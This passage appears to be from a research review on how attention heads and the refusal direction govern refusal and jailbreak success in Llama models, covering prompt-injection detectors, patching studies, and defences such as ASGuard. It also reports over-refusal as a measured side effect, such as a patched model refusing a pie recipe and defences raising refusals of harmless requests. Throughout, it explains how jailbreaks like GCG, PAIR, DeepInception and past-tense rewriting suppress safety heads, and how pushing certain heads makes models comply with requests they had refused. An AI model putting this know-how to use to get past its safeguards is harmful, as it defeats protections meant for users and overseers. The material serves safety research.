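They also trained a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was between 84% and 100% accurate on the original data, which suggests that high accuracy there requires little understanding of harm. A similar baseline would be useful for attention detectors. If a classifier given only the prompt's length and its most common words does about as well as the detector, the attention weights add little information.

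Wang and colleagues' probes used the running state, so attention detectors may be less vulnerable. In Kawasaki and Lee's comparison, classifiers based on the running state transferred to new test sets worse than either attention method, with an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for the version with separate head weights. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that attention weights contain less information about particular keywords, which would make those keywords harder for a classifier to memorise.

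But attention detectors also do worse on long inputs. After training on short synthetic examples, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 0.97 on a test set of short prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the tool results are long. The focus score depends on length even without an attack. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would have a focus score of 0.20 next to 80 tokens of data and 0.01 next to 1,980. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of attacked and harmless AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped.

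Kawasaki and Lee also tested attacks on an email assistant. To create closely matched harmless examples, they had a language model rewrite each of 272 attack emails, removing the hidden instruction and keeping the rest. Attention Tracker, again trained on the synthetic examples, still had an average AUROC of 0.89, which is good evidence that it detects more than the general style of the email. But removing the instruction also shortens the email, and the rewriting may have left other traces. Replacing the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length would control for length.

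A test of this kind can show that a detector recognises attacks, but it can't explain why some attacks succeed, because it counts failed attempts as attacks too. Explaining success requires comparing successful and failed attempts of the same form and similar length. The safety probes in the poetry study come closest to this comparison, and their accuracy was only about 66%.

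## Which attention heads carry refusal in Llama models?

Several studies have found small groups of attention heads that affect whether a Llama model refuses, but the heads differ between studies. Most of these studies measure or change head outputs, which can show that a head matters but not that its attention map explains why.

If doubling a head's output makes the model refuse more often, the head affects refusal, even though its heatmap looks the same before and after the change.

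### Patching refusal into harmless requests

Two of the researchers who later found the refusal direction first studied individual attention heads. In 2023, they wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions for Llama-2-7B-chat that differed only in the object the user wanted to make, such as a bomb or a pie. Any difference between two runs therefore had to come from the object.

They defined a refusal score as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure" as the first word of the answer. This score clearly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. They then patched activations from harmful instructions into harmless ones to see which raised the score.

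They first copied the whole running state at one position and one layer. Unsurprisingly, copying an early layer's state at the object's position in effect replaced the pie with a bomb, and copying a late layer's state at the last position transferred the answer. But copying the state at one of the final template tokens, in layers 5 to 15, also raised the score. After this change, the model refused while still describing the task as making a pie. Llama-2 therefore seems to represent the task and its harmfulness separately at that token.

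Most of this effect came from head outputs in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Patching only these six at that token produced something close to a refusal, and doubling their contributions made the refusal explicit. In one case the model refused to explain how to make a pie, on the grounds that such food could promote unhealthy eating habits.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers weakened the same six heads on harmful instructions, but the model still refused. These heads were enough to cause a refusal, but the model had other ways to produce one.

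The study was small and covered one kind of harmful request, although four of the heads also stood out when the researchers changed the prompt template. It also did not isolate the role of attention, because patching a head's output copies the combined effects of its attention weights and its content.

### From heads to a direction

The six heads added similar vectors to the running state. The researchers averaged these vectors and, by adding the average to a harmless prompt, made the model refuse without patching any heads. This helps explain why weakening six heads had so little effect, since any other component that adds a similar vector could replace them.

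In 2024 the group moved away from attention heads altogether. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a post that previewed the paper by Arditi and colleagues, explains why. They had been looking for a refusal circuit, a set of connected components that together produce refusal. Several kinds of patching gave them a rough outline of the circuit but little insight into how it worked. They then turned to the idea that many different harmful requests produce one common signal in the running state.

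They also suggest why the circuit was hard to find. Models learn to refuse only in the last stages of training, and some research indicates that these stages adjust existing circuits rather than build new ones. If so, refusal may have no components of its own.

The researchers added the direction to 128 harmless prompts at a single layer, matching its average strength in harmful prompts. This keeps the running state closer to values the model produces by itself, so the refusals are less likely to come from general damage.

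The refusal direction doesn't show how the model gets from harmful text to refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* lists this as an open question, and answering it requires tracing the direction back to the components that write it.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that determine whether a model refuses a request or continues the text. They compared two prompts that contain the same harmful request and the same short opening of a compliant answer. In the clean prompt, the opening is part of the user's text, and the model usually refuses. In the jailbreak prompt, the opening comes after the user's turn, as if the model had already begun to answer.

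Deng and colleagues use path patching, a stricter form of activation patching. Ordinary patching lets every later component react to the copied value, while path patching holds other components at their original values so that the change can travel only along a chosen path. They replace one head's output and keep everything else as it was, which isolates the head's direct effect on the next word.

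They measure this effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), a number that is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Their score for a head is

score = D(clean‖jailbreak) − D(clean‖patched)

According to the paper, the patched run is a clean run with one head's output copied from the jailbreak run, and a high score marks an important head. These statements are inconsistent, because if a head has no effect, the patched run is identical to the clean run, the second term is 0, and the score is as high as it can be.

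The formula works if the patch goes the other way, from the clean run into the jailbreak run. The table uses an invented divergence of 2.0 between the clean and jailbreak runs:

| | Jailbreak output copied into the clean run | Clean output copied into the jailbreak run |
|---|---|---|
| Head with no effect | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |
| Head with some effect | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

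Deng and colleagues probably ran the patching in the second direction but described it as the first. They interpret a high score as a return towards clean behaviour, which fits only the second column. Some of their ten highest-scoring heads also changed attack success when switched off, while random heads hardly changed it. That would be odd if the ranking favoured heads with no effect.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, the heads with the largest effects were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Deng and colleagues call a head a safety head if attacks succeed more often without it, and a continuation head if they succeed less often. They then multiplied the outputs of one, two or three safety heads by five. The table shows attack success on three sets of harmful requests:

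| Test set | No change | One head | Two heads | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 21% | 14% | 16% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 41% | 25% | 16% |

Amplifying three heads cut attack success by more than two thirds on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and by somewhat less on JailbreakBench. The test did not include random heads for comparison, and multiplying the outputs of any three heads by five might disturb the model enough to stop some harmful answers. The answers were also only 32 tokens long, so the test can miss a model that starts by refusing and complies later.

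Tests of a related defence do include a control with random heads. For each new token, the defence runs the model once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the last two runs' logits to the normal logits. On Llama-2, this lowered attack success from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. With random heads instead, the rates were 24% and 53%.

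This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The exact figures are probably optimistic, because Deng and colleagues compared four strengths of the defence on the same two test sets and reported the one that did best overall.

To find out what the safety heads do, Deng and colleagues gave each model harmful requests and asked it to say only whether each request was harmful. Llama-2 recognised 89% of harmful requests normally, 96% with the safety heads amplified and 52% with them switched off. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplification lowered recognition from 97% to 45%. They conclude that the heads help Llama-2 recognise harm, while in Qwen they produce the refusal itself. Amplifying heads that produce refusal might well turn a "yes" into a "no", but so might general disruption of the model, and this test had no comparison with random heads to rule that out.

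### Heads that attacks suppress

Yin and colleagues took the refusal direction from layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and traced it backwards. They used the value and output matrices of earlier heads to work out what each head would have to add to strengthen that direction later.

They then measured each head's contribution at the end of the prompt for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for successful attacks based on those same refused requests. Successful attacks were rare, so of about 10,000 attempts, only 378 on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 gave a usable pair of a refused request and a successful attack.

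To compare two sets of contributions, Yin and colleagues calculated how much their distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. A head counts as responding to harm if the harmless and harmful sets overlap by less than 0.5. It counts as changed by attacks if the harmful and attack sets do:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 480 | 416 |
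| Respond to harm, little changed by attacks | 43 | 80 |
| Respond to harm, suppressed by attacks | 20 | 21 |
| Respond to harm, strengthened by attacks | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened ones are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama-3, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45, so the data don't show a natural group of about 20.

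As published, the tracing procedure passes the direction back only through heads. It leaves out the simplest route, in which whatever a head adds to the running state stays there until layer 12 or 14. This weakness matters most for the early layers, because the traced direction for a head in layer 0 describes an effect that has to pass through another head in every layer in between.

An intervention avoids some of this problem because it tests behaviour. When Yin and colleagues pushed the suppressed heads' outputs against their traced directions, both models complied with most of the harmful requests they had refused. The same push on random heads had a much smaller effect. So these heads influence refusal, even if the traced directions don't describe exactly how.

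The strengthened heads are the basis for Yin and colleagues' claim, in their summary for general readers, that a model may still "know" a request is unsafe and fail to refuse it. The signal they measure persists during a successful attack but is weaker. In the layers after the traced ones, the average size of the heads' contributions was 44% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2, and 28% lower in Llama-3.

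Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced what remained by another 18% and 14%, so most of it must come from elsewhere. The measure also ignores sign, so a head that pushes away from refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it.

### Reading the heads to detect attacks

Yin and colleagues also built a detector from these contributions. It doesn't require training the model and uses only one forward pass. For each prompt, it standardises the contributions, averages the highest ones and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

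They tested the detector on ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts and report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.888 overall, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful prompts. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.752, compared with 0.664 for the model's own refusals. However, on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attempts, the Llama-2 detector did no better than the model's refusals (0.880 compared with 0.885).

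These results provide little evidence about the 17 strengthened heads in Llama-3, because the detector for that model uses a signal spread over most of the network. It averages the 875 highest contributions from 1,055 components (the model has only 1,024 attention heads).

The detector also raises many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful. On a set of such prompts, the Llama-3 version passed only 42%, though the model itself answered even fewer, 33%. These false alarms suggest that much of the signal reflects a prompt's wording rather than its intent.

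### One refusal head and seven attacks

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examined how seven kinds of jailbreak affect the same few components, chosen by how directly each one promotes a refusal word.

Researchers can convert a head's output into logits the same way they convert the final running state. For Llama-2-7B, He and colleagues took each head's contribution to the logit for "Sorry" and subtracted its contribution to the logit for "Sure". One head in layer 21 promoted refusal far more than any other, and one head in layer 26 stood out for promoting an affirmative answer. When they converted the layer 21 head's output on harmful prompts into words, the top results included "sorry".

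This method, logit attribution, is an observation, and later components might cancel what a head adds.

The same two heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2. This fits the suggestion that chat training adjusts existing components, though similarities in how the two models were trained may also explain the overlap.

He and colleagues then measured the two heads under attack, on a scale where 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful prompts and the affirmation head's normal level on harmless ones. The results for five of the attacks on Llama-2-7B were:

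| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz (varied templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that all the attacks suppress the refusal signal and enhance the affirmative one. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head almost exactly at its normal level, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz barely raise the affirmation head. Only DeepInception and two attacks not shown here clearly do both. If the averages include prompts that the model refused, that could explain some of the unchanged values.

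*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also reports that different attacks on Llama-2 weaken different heads. The eight heads with the most influence on safety for each prompt had consistently lower combined influence in jailbreak prompts than in the original harmful ones. A heatmap of one well-known refusal head could therefore look normal during a successful attack that weakens other heads.

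### Heads that respond to the past tense

A head can also help a jailbreak without being involved in refusal. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) studied a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests in the past tense, so that they resemble questions about history. The jailbreak worked on 42% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To find the heads involved, they built circuits from requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and from requests that it refused in both. They kept the heads that appeared only, or mainly, in the first set of circuits. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is much faster than patching every connection but less exact.

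Setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered attack success from 42% to 29%, while removing random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points across the models studied. The zeroed heads evidently help the attack, which is the opposite of what safety heads do. Several of them respond to tense. For two heads, a probe distinguished past from present tense with 73% and 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

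Park and colleagues propose that the heads detect the past tense and send later components a signal that the question is historical, which prevents a refusal. The removal test supports the heads' role in the attack, but the evidence for this signal is indirect. The team also found that intervening only on the heads most responsive to tense worked less well than intervening on the whole group, so tense detection can't be the full explanation.

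Their defence, ASGuard, first learns how much to strengthen or weaken each entry in these heads' outputs so that the model refuses. It then trains the model on refusals while this adjustment is active, and finally removes the adjustment. In theory, the model has to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads. The table compares ASGuard with ordinary training on past-tense refusals, which made up 30% of the training data:

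| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of difficult harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 28.9% |
| Vulnerable heads removed | 29% | 34.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 3% | 80.3% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% |

ASGuard balances blocking attacks and answering harmless requests better than ordinary refusal training does, but it still more than doubles refusals of harmless requests, so much of the drop in attack success could come from a general increase in refusing. Removing the heads had a smaller effect, but it is better evidence about what they do because refusals of harmless requests rose by only about 6 points.

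When Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuits after training, ten of the vulnerable heads no longer appeared in them. Probes could still read tense from some of these heads at least as well as before. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model uses information about tense without removing it.

### Do the studies find the same heads?

Even on similar models, the studies point to heads in different layers:

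| Study | Model | What makes a head count | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 patching experiments | Llama-2-7B | Its output makes the model refuse a harmless request | 5–10 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | It directly changes the next word in a jailbreak | 15–17, 25–27 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | It favours "Sorry" over "Sure", or the reverse | 21, 26 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Attacks reduce or increase its contribution to refusal | 0–3, 5–12 |
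| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | It matters mainly when past-tense attacks succeed | 0–13 for the heads they discuss |

The methods make some of this disagreement unavoidable. Yin and colleagues analyse only the layers up to the one where they extract the refusal direction, so they couldn't have found the refusal head in layer 21. Deng and He look for direct effects on the next word. This favours late layers, because an early head usually influences the answer by changing what later components do.

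The heads might therefore belong to different stages of one process. Early heads could collect information about the request, middle heads could write the refusal direction, and late heads could turn that direction into words such as "sorry". The 2023 experiments led to a similar hypothesis, in which the model first computes a signal for harmfulness and later uses it to write the answer. A researcher could test this by patching the six heads from 2023 and checking whether the refusal head in layer 21 responds.

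Studies that use similar methods don't match well either. Deng and He both measured direct effects in Llama-2-7B, but Deng and colleagues don't single out layer 21. The two studies used different prompts, and Deng's jailbreak ends with the start of an agreeable reply, which may involve heads that have no role with other prompts.

The results on removing heads also differ. In the 2023 experiments, the model still refused after six heads were weakened. A 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, as summarised by He and colleagues, found that removing a few heads makes a model much less safe. Both can be true if other heads can replace the six but not the ones Zhou's group found.

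### Does a change in attention explain a head's effect?

None of these studies compares each head's effect on refusal with the change in its attention map. Arditi and colleagues came close by comparing eight heads with and without an adversarial suffix, but they did not determine whether the shift in attention caused the heads to contribute less to refusal.

Yin and colleagues come closest to answering this question for Llama models. They split each head's contribution by the tokens it comes from, multiplying each token's attention weight by how far its content points towards refusal. The attack text lowered the contribution of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about as much.

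This shows which part of the prompt matters, but it combines attention weight and content. A contribution of −1.5 could come from a weight of 0.75 multiplied by a content value of −2, or from a weight of 0.30 multiplied by a content value of −5. Only the weight of 0.75 would stand out in a heatmap of attention weights.

Studies that only remove heads can also miss heads that matter for safety. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) claims that removing some safety heads has little effect, yet the model becomes unsafe when those heads attend to the wrong tokens. This is possible if the model can compensate for a missing signal but not for a misleading one.

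The pairs that Yin and colleagues collected would allow a direct test. For each head, a researcher could copy the head's output on the refused request into the run on the matching attack and measure how much more likely a refusal becomes. In a separate run, the researcher could restore only the head's balance of attention between the request and the template, leaving the content at each position as it was in the attack. If restoring the attention balance recovered most of the effect of copying the full output, the attention map would explain why that head matters.
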